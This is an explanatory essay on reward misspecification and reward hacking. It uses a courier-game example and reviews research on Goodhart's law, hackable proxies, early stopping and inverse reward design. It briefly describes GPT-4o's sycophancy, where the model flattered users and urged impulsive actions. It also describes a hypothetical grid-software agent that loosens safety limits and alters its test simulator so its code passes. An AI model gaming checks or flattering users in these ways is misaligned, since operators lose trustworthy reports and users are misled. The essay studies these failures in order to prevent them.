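There is a simple reason to expect a moderately wrong weight to do less damage than a missing one. Take the second studio, whose courier needs four seconds of repairs for every hit. Its goal is to minimise time + 4 × hits, so a deduction of 4 per hit is exactly right. Suppose the designer deducts only 1, and the courier learns to minimise time + hits. For any run,

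time + 4 × hits ≤ 4 × (time + hits)

The courier's run has the lowest possible time + hits. This minimum is no higher than the lowest possible time + 4 × hits, because counting hits for less never raises a run's total. The run's true total, time + 4 × hits, is at most four times its time + hits, so it is at most four times the best achievable true total. On level A the loss is much smaller. The courier picks the reckless crossing, which takes 36 seconds including repairs, when the brisk one would take 34.

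With a deduction of zero, there is no such limit. If the level allowed it, the courier would take 50 hits, which would take 200 seconds to repair, to arrive one second sooner.

The same argument works for any number of components, as long as they are all costs. If we rescale the weights so that none is too high, and none is then too low by more than a factor of c, the true cost is at most c times the minimum. The bound doesn't hold for rewards that mix costs with benefits, because the two can nearly cancel, and a small error in one weight can then change the total by a large proportion.

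### What happens to attributes the reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study omission in a more general model. The state of the world has L attributes, and the reward mentions only J of them, with J smaller than L. The model assumes the following:

- The designer's utility is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- The attributes compete for a shared resource. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and increases with every attribute.
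- Every attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The reward is continuous and increases with every attribute it mentions, and the agent keeps improving it towards the highest achievable value.

Now suppose the agent settles on a state where some omitted attribute is above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly frees some of the resource, which the agent can use to raise an attribute that earns reward. The original state therefore did not maximize reward, so the agent can settle only where every omitted attribute is at its minimum. The argument does not depend on the weights, so no reweighting of the J attributes can protect the others.

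This outcome can be tolerable if the minimum is tolerable. In the paper's example, the designer of a recommender system cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best total is 20, with 5 for each. An agent rewarded only for revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1 and lets the other two fall to zero, for a total of 14.1.

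A second theorem gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit. The possible states with at least a given utility must form a compact set, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimising the reward eventually takes utility below any given level, however low. The condition holds, for example, when utility and the constraint are both sums over the attributes, each attribute gives diminishing returns for the resource it uses, and the constraint keeps rising at some minimum rate. The agent then keeps reducing the omitted attributes by the same amount for gains that add less and less utility.

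The assumption of a shared resource often fails. In Riverraid, for example, an attribute omitted from the reward rose along with a rewarded one. The reward for surviving without shooting leaves out the game score, but agents with larger networks still scored more points in the game because they survived longer and so passed more checkpoints.

Agents also don't optimise completely, and the environment may limit the damage. Even without an off-course penalty, Sony AI's racing agent completed most of its laps without leaving the course. On level A, a courier with no deduction for hits takes four hits, because no crossing has more. The model predicts the direction in which an omitted attribute will change more reliably than the size of the change.

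Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is to require the agent to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that the designer can write a reward on the included attributes that measures real gains. This is hard to arrange because the agent would have to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The second is to replace the reward at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. This guarantees improvement for a while if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often the reward is replaced. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, even if each reward includes only two attributes. The designer keeps revising the reward, as in the usual tuning loop, but the revisions change which components it contains.

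### Adding a component changes the balance

The old weights may no longer work after a designer adds a missing component. Suppose players can applaud the courier, and the designer adds applause to its reward. On level A, the reckless crossing earns 3 points of applause and the others earn none. At w = 4, the reckless crossing now scores −33 and the brisk one still scores −34, so the courier switches to the reckless crossing.

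Neither w nor the level has changed, and a hit still carries the same penalty as four seconds. But the reckless crossing had been only 2 points behind, and the applause more than makes up the difference. The lower end of w's working range has risen from 3.33 to 4.33.

OpenAI has described a similar problem in a language model. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

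OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, and that these signals and "their relative weighting" shape the model's behaviour. The update it examines added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI adds that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers, which likely amplified the shift.

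The company calls its explanation an early assessment. It gives no weights, and it blames the combination of changes, not the new signal alone.

Before launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did a small user trial. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI says it is adding one that does. Its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the company is revising its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

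### Can better tuning be enough?

The case for tuning rests mainly on experience. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most reported examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by modifying the objective. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who is far more pessimistic about the long run, also considers this kind of trial and error, the "usual agent debugging loop", a great approach for today in his Alignment Forum post *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).

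In the racing game Coast Runners, an agent's boat spun in circles, on fire, collecting points. Programmers could add waypoints to the reward or remove the objects that the boat was hitting for points. The first fix adds a component to the reward and the second changes the environment, so neither changes the weights. Experience with such fixes supports revising rewards in general, but it is much weaker evidence of what tuning can do when the components stay the same.

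Byrnes argues against relying on tuning for much more capable agents. He is responding to a proposal by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, though he isn't sure he understands it correctly. As he reads it, a powerful agent's reward would combine, say, 100 real-world measurements, such as a user's body mass index, a company's profits or the number of likes on Facebook. A smaller learning system would choose the coefficients based on feedback from people pressing a good or bad button. Byrnes objects that if every such reward leads to dangerous behaviour, it doesn't matter how cleverly the system chooses the coefficients.

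The inference is sound. Level D was a small example of it, where no deduction per hit makes the courier choose the brisk crossing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model provides another example whenever every reward in a family omits the same attribute.

The premise is harder to establish. Byrnes supports it by describing how particular rewards could go wrong, which doesn't rule out every combination of 100 measurements. A larger family of reward functions can also contain a good one when a smaller family doesn't. On level D, for example, adding a penalty for hits after the second was enough to make the brisk crossing the best. Byrnes thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, but he says nobody has found it.

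So tuning can be enough only if the family already contains a good reward. For a weighted sum, the designer can partly check this before training by listing pairs of runs, marking the better run in each, computing each run's component totals, and looking for weights that rank every pair correctly. This is a linear programming problem of the kind Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill use to fit weights to preferences. On level D, no such weights exist, so the designer can stop tuning and change the components.

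Any solution covers only the runs on the list, and a capable agent may find a run that nobody thought to include. Marklund and colleagues argue that this danger grows with capability. They study fixed rewards that depend only on outcomes, and give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent does worse than a policy that knows nothing about its environment. Under those conditions, a safe reward would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. By their measure, eleven 32-bit weights can supply at most 352 bits, although the choice of components also supplies some information.

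The result depends on abstract conditions, and it is uncertain how closely any real system meets them. It also applies to rewards learned from data, so replacing hand-set weights with learned ones would not avoid the problem. In the model, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes, even though the reward is imperfect.

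## Goodhart's law and changes in the environment

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of artificial agents, quotes him in full. Most people know a shorter version of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

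Goodhart's remark concerns pressure, which may not be why weights go stale. A courier may face no more pressure on a new level than it did on the old one. Stale weights still resemble an example of the law, because a designer relies on a number that produces good behaviour and then it stops working.

### Four ways a proxy breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

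- *Regressional*: the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the difference between them. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, a coach drafts basketball players by height alone and misses everything else that makes a good player.
- *Extremal*: optimisation leads to extreme cases, where the usual relationship no longer holds. The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk.
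- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of informative answers, which tend to be both long and good. A developer who rewards length gets longer answers that are no better.
- *Adversarial*: someone games the proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention universities that reject their most qualified applicants in order to look more selective and improve their ratings.

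### Whether a changed world counts

Taken literally, none of the four variants covers a proxy that fails because the world changed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2018), introduces them as ways that proxies break "when you optimize for them". Manheim and Garrabrant likewise write that the importance of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy. But the courier's weight of 4 fails on level B even if the courier trains with the same algorithm and for the same time as on level A.

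Extremal Goodhart comes closest to the problem of stale weights, because both involve relying on a proxy outside the range where it worked. In the extremal case, strong optimisation leads outside that range. With stale weights, the studio changes the level, and even ordinary training can then end up outside it.

The designer can also be seen as the one who optimises too hard. A designer who keeps whichever weight does best on level A is using success on that level as a proxy for success on all levels. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) note in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that overfitting can count as an instance of Goodhart's law. This fits a designer who tries dozens of weights and picks the best of several noisy results, but it fits the courier less well, because its designer stopped after three attempts. A weight of 9 would still have worked on level B, but on level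 A it produces exactly the same behaviour as a weight of 4, so more tuning there would have given the designer no reason to prefer either.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that the strength of the Goodhart effect depends on how the error is distributed. They model the proxy M as the goal G plus a random error ξ. If the error follows a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. If it follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the highest-scoring options mostly have enormous errors, and among them a higher M goes with a lower G. They suggest that this strong Goodhart effect may affect almost any algorithm in a complex environment that the algorithm itself modifies, and that tests before deployment can miss it.

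In such an environment, optimisation and change are hard to separate. If players respond to a successful courier by laying traps along its usual route, the courier's success causes the level to change.

### The Lucas critique

Stale weights resemble a problem in economics more closely than they resemble any of the four variants. In 1976, Robert Lucas criticised predicting the effects of a new policy from patterns in past data. Such patterns reflect the choices people made under the old conditions, and people choose differently when conditions change.

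The standard example is inflation and unemployment. A government notices that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high, so it raises inflation to create jobs. But the pattern came from a time when workers and firms didn't expect the extra inflation. Once they expect it, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear.

"A deduction of 4 produces one hit" is a pattern of the same kind. It describes how a well-trained courier responds to a reward on level A, and the best response depends on the level. Lucas's followers try to build models on quantities that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and derive the new behaviour from those. The second studio already has such a quantity, because each hit requires four seconds of repairs on every level.

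In Lucas's main examples, the policymaker causes the change by adopting a new policy, whereas in the move to level B, the level changes and the reward stays the same. Lucas's argument still applies because it only requires the courier to adapt to its circumstances, not to optimise harder than before.

### When raising the proxy can never do harm

If a changed environment can turn a good proxy into a bad one, a designer would like a proxy that is safe to optimise without limit. Skalse and colleagues work out when one exists. They call two rewards *hackable* if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

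J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the policies' scores under the two rewards. If there is no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. The definition always refers to a particular environment and a particular set of policies.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. Rounding the weights can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning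 the kitchen.

The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can also be random, no useful proxy is unhackable. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies only if one of them gives every policy the same score or both rank all policies identically. Considering only near-optimal policies, or only almost deterministic ones, doesn't make a useful unhackable proxy possible.

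The second studio's courier shows why randomness matters so much. Suppose its designer deducts 5 points per hit instead of the correct 4.

| Policy on level A | Goal: time + 4 × hits | Proxy: time + 5 × hits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 40 | 40 |
| Brisk | 34 | 35 |
| Reckless | 36 | 40 |
| Careful or brisk, by coin toss | 37 | 37.5 |

(Lower is better in both columns.)

The goal and the proxy don't rank any two of the three pure crossings in opposite orders. The proxy ties two crossings that the goal ranks differently, which the definition allows. But the goal ranks the reckless crossing above the coin toss, while the proxy ranks it below, so the goal and proxy are hackable once the courier can choose at random.

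Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without giving them all the same score. The proof gradually changes the true reward towards one that reverses part of its ranking, and stops where two policies tie. The deduction of 5 is such a point, because the careful and reckless crossings are the first pair to change order as the deduction rises from 4, and they tie at exactly 5.

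That safety is specific to level A. If the studio makes the level 35% longer, the brisk crossing takes 44.5 seconds including repairs and the reckless one takes 43, so the reckless crossing is now better by the goal. With a deduction of 5, the brisk crossing still scores better under the proxy, 45.5 against 47 (lower is better). The proxy is now hackable even among the pure crossings, although neither the goal nor the reward has changed.

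Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that unhackability is a very strict standard. On the original level A, a courier with a deduction of 5 still takes the brisk crossing, which is best for the goal, so the hackable proxy does no harm there. The definition also counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which training is unlikely to find. For example, Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They still recommend checking any policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

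### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that allows for imperfect but useful proxies. They start from a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy does. The definition applies to both hand-written and learned rewards.

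Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. It applies only to rewards that were reasonable to optimise, and it allows any loss that leaves the new policy at least as good as the base policy.

The courier's original designer can apply this definition on levels A and B. Suppose the base policy alternates between the careful and brisk crossings, the true reward for any run within the hit limit is minus its time, and we measure the correlation over whole runs.

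| Run | True reward | Designed reward at w = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level A, careful | −40 | −40 |
| Level A, brisk | −30 | −34 |
| Level B, careful | −80 | −80 |
| Level B, brisk | −60 | −64 |

The correlation is perfect on both levels because the base policy makes only two kinds of run, and both rewards rank them the same way. On level A, training on the designed reward produces a courier that is always brisk, which improves on the base policy. On level B, it produces a reckless courier that exceeds the hit limit every time. A designer who checked only the correlation would see no difference between the levels, because the base policy never makes a reckless run.

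### Why results improve and then get worse

A bad proxy often helps at first, which makes it easy to trust. Karwowski and colleagues explain this with the same geometry that determines the working range. The policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space.

Suppose training starts in the middle of the solid and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. It moves straight along the proxy's direction until it reaches a face. The true reward also rises along this path, as long as its direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's. At the face, the path has to turn and follow the surface. It still raises the proxy, but it may now lower the true reward.

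The true reward can fall after the turn only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the face. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy rises less per unit of distance on each new stretch of such a path. Each new face is therefore closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction, which makes the second angle smaller, so the risk that the true reward will fall grows as optimisation continues.

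Suppose a courier on level B starts by always taking the careful crossing. At w = 4, learning the brisk crossing raises its score from −80 to −64, and the designer gets a faster delivery within the hit limit. Learning the reckless crossing then raises the score to −56 but breaks the limit. On level A, training ends at the brisk crossing, because switching to the reckless one would lower the score from −34 to −36.

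To find out how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments, including grids, grids with a cliff edge, branching trees, and environments with random transitions and up to 512 states. In each one, they drew two random rewards, treated the first as the true reward, and built ten proxies that changed step by step from the first reward to the second. They varied optimisation strength by making the policy more or less random.

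In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward fell below its peak as optimisation got stronger. The drops tended to be larger when the proxy was at a wider angle to the true reward, and slightly larger when the agent gave more weight to later rewards. The number of states made no clear difference.

The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards, and random rewards are a poor model of rewards tuned by a designer. It also includes only cases where the true reward fell from its peak. In the other cases, the true reward may have stopped rising well below the best possible value. The pattern also appears outside toy environments. Karwowski and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues, who found that language models trained on a learned reward follow a similar curve, which is less pronounced when the reward model is larger or has more training data.

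### Stopping early, and what it costs

If the true reward rises before it falls, the designer can try to stop training at the peak. The difficulty is that the designer can't see the true reward during training. Karwowski and colleagues assume instead that the designer can put an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should then stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

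(J₁(πᵢ₊₁) − J₁(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin(θ) × ‖R₁‖

The left side is the next step's gain in proxy reward, divided by the distance between the old and new occupancy measures. On the right, ‖R₁‖ is the size of the proxy reward without the parts that don't affect how it ranks policies. When the left side falls below the right side, the next step would lower at least one of the possible true rewards.

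In the experiments, the rule prevented the drop in every case, but it also gave up true reward. The average loss ranged from about 10% in the environments with random transitions to about 44% in those with a cliff. The rule is pessimistic because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ would fall, even though most of the others would still rise. The losses were smaller when θ was small.

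The courier's chart of hits and seconds can stand in for the occupancy measures. At w = 4, the size of the reward is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.12. On level B, the step from careful to brisk covers a distance of about 20 and gains 16 points, or 0.80 per unit. The step from brisk to reckless covers about the same distance but gains only 8 points, or 0.40 per unit. On level A, the first step gains 0.60 per unit and the second would lose points. This is where a courier that starts with the careful crossing ends up:

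| Assumed angle θ | Threshold | Level A | Level B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5° | 0.36 | Brisk | Reckless |
| 8° | 0.57 | Brisk | Brisk |
| 10° | 0.72 | Careful | Brisk |

An angle of 5 degrees is too small to prevent the failure on level B. An angle of 10 degrees prevents it, but on level A it leaves the courier on the careful crossing, 10 seconds slower than the designer wants. (These angles treat one hit and one second as equal distances. Occupancy measures don't require such a choice.)

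Stopping early therefore needs its own tuned number, θ, which can also go out of date. The part of a reward that can't affect the ranking of policies depends on the environment's dynamics, so the angle between the same two rewards can differ from one level to another. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the true angle is larger than θ, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

### A more capable learner or a new level

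Suppose the studio has two learners, both fully trained at w = 4. One lacks the skill to make the reckless run, and the other can make any of the three runs.

| | Less capable learner | More capable learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level A | Brisk | Brisk |
| Level B | Brisk | Reckless |

The studio can end up with the same reckless courier, with the same reward on the same level, in two ways. If it starts with the more capable learner on level A, the courier becomes reckless after the move to level B, and the designer will say that the weight went stale. If it starts with the less capable learner on level B, the courier becomes reckless when the better learner replaces it, and the designer will blame stronger optimisation.

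The underlying fault is also the same. The designed reward subtracts points for each hit, whereas the goal is to keep hits below a limit. This difference shows only on a level where reckless play raises the total reward, and only with a learner good enough to exploit it. In their experiments with larger networks, Pan and colleagues changed only the learner and saw similarly sudden failures.

The two cases have different fixes. On level B, the studio can prevent the failure by limiting the courier's skill or by stopping its training at the brisk crossing. But the weight of 4 is still outside the level's working range, so the failure returns if the courier later improves.

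Limiting the courier works there only because the unwanted crossing needs more optimisation than the intended one. On the slippery level C, a weight of 9 makes the courier too careful. A learner that can't make the reckless run still takes the careful crossing, so limiting the courier doesn't help. If training starts from a reckless courier, it may pass through the brisk crossing before reaching the careful one, but only a designer who already knows that the brisk crossing is right can tell when to stop. A weight between 1.67 and 5 makes the brisk crossing the best one for both learners.

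### How much a fixed reward would have to contain

Marklund and colleagues' March 2026 result on fixed, outcome-based rewards involves both a capable agent and an environment the designer doesn't know in advance. In their model, the designer first chooses the reward. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward.

They define a result as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold v, set somewhere between the values of two outcomes. In the first, a robot with an untrained controller has no information about its environment, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. In the second, an extremely capable robot has complete information about its environment but none about what people want. It maximises a random function of its camera images and might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

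The theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the designed reward must contain about the true one if the agent is to reach the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))]

Here u is slightly above the average value of optimising an unrelated reward, and p measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, we find the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about in each possible environment, then average over the environments. The largest of these averages is p.

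With v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the bracketed term is about 2.3 bits. If even the most attainable outcome has a p of one in a thousand, the reward needs at least 2,300 bits, far more than the 352 bits in eleven 32-bit weights.

The factor 1/p accounts for changes in the environment. The designer needs a contingency plan with roughly 1/p safe outcomes, because any one of them may be impossible in the environment where the agent finds itself. If some outcome were attainable everywhere, p would be 1 and the minimum would fall to about 2.3 bits. Writing a reward for one known level is therefore far easier than writing one for every level the studio might build.

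Two further assumptions limit what the theorem implies for weighted rewards. The true reward must be independent of what is attainable, and the values of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution. Under the second assumption, knowing that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. The courier's outcomes are far from independent in this way, since a run of 31 seconds with one hit is almost as good as a run of 30 seconds with one hit. A weighted sum works only because a few components can describe a very large number of runs.

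Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, which is independent of the values of other groups. If the outcomes in a group are also attainable in the same environments, the minimum stays just as high. This independence between groups still rules out the smooth trade-offs that weights express. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

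Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. The agent is rewarded for few outages and for code that passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces shutdowns, and modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. A designer could patch this failure after identifying it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

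They also prove what they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits the designer can supply, some reward and some strength of optimisation together do better than the best uninformed policy, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The theorem doesn't give a way to find the right strength or guarantee that a reward the designer already has will work.

None of these theorems covers a reward that the designer keeps revising while the agent acts. Marklund and colleagues expect revision to make the initial reward matter less, because the designer can respond to what the agent does and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open when revision would be enough to prevent catastrophe.

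## Inferring the goal from the weights a designer chose

On level A, weights of 4 and 9 produce the same courier, so a designer who chooses 4 has only narrowed the weight to between 3.33 and 10. A courier that uses the 4 on level B treats it as exact. In *inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the agent instead treats the designed reward as evidence about the intended goal and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

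"Inverse Reward Design" compares inferring a designer's goal from the chosen weights to how people interpret speech. Someone who hears that "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. An agent can reason the same way about the rewards the designer could have written but didn't.

### From the goal to the reward and back

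The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work. The better the behaviour a reward produces in the training environment, judged by the true goal, the more likely the designer is to choose it:

P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β × w·F(v))

Here v stands for the weights the designer writes, w for the weights that would express the goal exactly, and M for the training environment. F(v) lists the total for each reward component earned by an agent trained on v in M, so the weighted sum w·F(v) is the true value of that agent's behaviour. β describes the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer picks weights at random, and at a high β almost always picks weights that produce the best behaviour available.

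Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal after the agent has seen v:

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·F(v)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the agent's prior probability for w. The normalising constant Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w·F(u)) over all the weights u that the designer could have written.

Without Z(w), the agent would favour goals under which every run scores well. The brisk crossing on level A scores −31 if a hit is really as bad as 1 second of delay and −34 if it is as bad as 4, so at β = 1 the first goal would look 20 times as likely as the second. But the reckless crossing scores −24 under the first goal, so a designer with that goal probably wouldn't have written a reward that produces the brisk one. Dividing by Z(w) accounts for this.

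Suppose the designer could have written any deduction from 0 to 20, β is 1, and the trained courier always takes its best crossing. After the designer writes w = 4, the likelihoods of some possible true deductions are as follows:

| True deduction per hit | Likelihood, relative to a true deduction of 4 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.997 |
| 12 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 0.005 |

The table would be the same if the designer had chosen a weight of 9, because the courier would behave the same way. As β grows, the likelihood becomes flat between 3.33 and 10 and falls to zero outside that range. The agent has therefore inferred the working range of level A, but every weight within it is still a candidate.

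### Why the constant is hard to compute

The courier has only three crossings, so Z(w) has only three different terms. Usually a designer could write infinitely many rewards, and to compute the term for each one, the agent has to solve a planning problem to find how it would behave under that reward. Statisticians call a distribution with this difficulty *doubly intractable*.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The simpler one draws a limited sample of possible rewards, solves the planning problem for each, and adds up the results. It worked better when they also included the candidate w in the sum. Without w, the sample could miss the best behaviour for w, which would make w look too likely.

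The other approximation replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over possible runs, raised to the power β. This amounts to a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The agent works out what it would do in the training environment under the designed reward, treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and looks for rewards that explain the demonstrations.

### Planning for the worst candidate

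An agent with a range of candidate goals still has to choose one course of action. Maximising the average score over the candidates ignores the uncertainty, because for a weighted sum it is the same as maximising the score at the average weight. The middle of the courier's range is 6.67, and at that weight the brisk and reckless crossings on level B both have a total penalty of 66.67.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the agent choose the run with the best score under the worst candidate:

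best run = the run ξ that maximises the minimum of w·F(ξ) over the candidates w

where F(ξ) now means the component totals of that run. For the courier, the worst candidate for any run with hits is a deduction of 10. The worst-case costs are:

| Crossing | Level B | Level C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 80 | **40** |
| Brisk | **70** | 50 |
| Reckless | 80 | 100 |

(Lower is better, and bold marks the crossing the courier takes.)

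On level B, this prevents the failure that a literal reading of w = 4 causes. On level C, the slippery level, it causes a new one. The courier takes the careful crossing, although the designer wants the brisk one, which the courier would have taken if it had used the weight of 4 literally. The designer doesn't mind the two hits on the brisk crossing, because they are within the designer's limit. But the agent considers only weighted sums of time and hits, so every candidate penalizes those two hits.

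The result also depends on what the agent compares each run with. If the courier measures every penalty on level C relative to the brisk crossing, that crossing's penalty is 0 under every candidate weight. The careful crossing takes 10 seconds longer but avoids two hits, so its penalty is +3.33 under the lowest candidate weight, and the courier chooses the brisk crossing after all. For each candidate weight, this comparison subtracts the same amount from every run's penalty. That wouldn't change the choice of an agent with a single set of weights, but it can change which run has the best worst case.

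Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this problem and tried several reference points. Comparing each run with the average totals from training worked best, perhaps because their test maps resembled the training maps. On level C, this comparison would still lead to the careful crossing, with a worst case of 6.67 against 10 for the brisk one. They also got better results by taking the worst candidate separately at each time step than by taking it over a whole run. The per-step method is more pessimistic, but it needs only one sampled candidate to penalise each kind of danger, while judging a whole run needs a single candidate that penalises all of them.

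### Lavaland

Their experiments use a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot has to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass if it can, and avoid lava, which the designer never thought about. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers counted how often the robot entered lava.

In the first two of four conditions, the robot has sensors for the features that matter:

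- *A new hazard.* The robot has a lava detector, but the training map has no lava, so any weight on the detector would have produced the same behaviour there. The candidates disagree about lava, and planning for the worst one keeps the robot away from it.
- *Sensors that stop agreeing.* Two sensors both identify the terrain correctly in training. On the test maps, lava looks like the target to one and like grass to the other. A robot that takes its reward literally may head for these cells. The inferring robot also considers rewards that rely on the other sensor, so it goes to the target that both sensors recognise.

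The last two conditions have no lava feature. Instead, each type of terrain produces 50 numbers drawn from its own normal distribution. The designer intends a reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, the designer fits a linear formula for the reward to 1,000 examples of these three terrains. In the other, the designer trains a classifier to label each cell as one of the three and bases the cell's reward on its label.

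With the linear formula, the inferring robot still avoided lava, and its results were essentially the same as with a lava detector. Many different sets of weights on the 50 numbers fit the training behaviour equally well, and some of them give lava a very low value. When the robot plans for the worst, it acts on those sets, so it avoids lava.

The classifier made the task much harder for every method. It has to give each lava cell one of the three familiar labels, and there is a fair chance it labels at least one lava cell as the target. Inference also got worse, because during inference the robot plans on terrain the classifier has already labelled.

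Lavaland is good evidence that an agent can respond sensibly to something its designer forgot, even when the reward function has no component for it. It is weaker evidence about stale weights, because the robot only has to notice that the training map left a value undetermined, and the safe response is always to keep away. On levels B and C, the reward components are the same as on level A, and the difficulty is deciding how to trade them off.

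### One reward for each level

A designer can narrow the range by providing more than one reward. Ratner and colleagues use the same model of the designer to combine rewards written for separate environments. Each reward counts as independent evidence about one common goal, so the agent multiplies the likelihoods:

P(w | v₁, …, vₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(v₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(vₙ | w, Mₙ)

To act in a new environment, the agent uses the average of the resulting distribution over w. The researchers combined the separate rewards this way in their user studies. In those studies, separate design was faster than joint design and led to less regret (the shortfall from the best possible behaviour) in new environments.

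Some of the advantage of separate design could have come from the inference, since joint tuning ordinarily doesn't use any. To check, the researchers applied the same inference to the jointly tuned rewards. Regret fell, but it was still significantly higher than with separate design, both on the grid maps and in the robot-arm study, in which 60 people set four weights.

Three follow-up studies on grid maps, with 80 participants each, examined when separate design helps. On average, separate design took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret than joint design, compared with 51.4% and 69.8% in the main studies. It helped most when each map contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With three, seven or nine maps instead of five, the difference in time was no longer significant, but the difference in regret remained.

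One of these studies varied how wide a range of weights worked on each map, which Ratner and colleagues call the "feasible rewards set". People needed less time on maps with a wide range, but rewards from maps with a narrow range led to less regret elsewhere. A weight that has to lie in a narrow range is probably close to the true one, so a map that is hard to tune for may be more useful to the designer than an easy one.

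In all these studies, a single hidden reward had generated the paths, so a common set of weights existed. The courier's designer can't be sure that one does. Tuning each level separately might produce a weight of 12 that works on level B and a weight of 3 that works on level C, when no single weight works on both.

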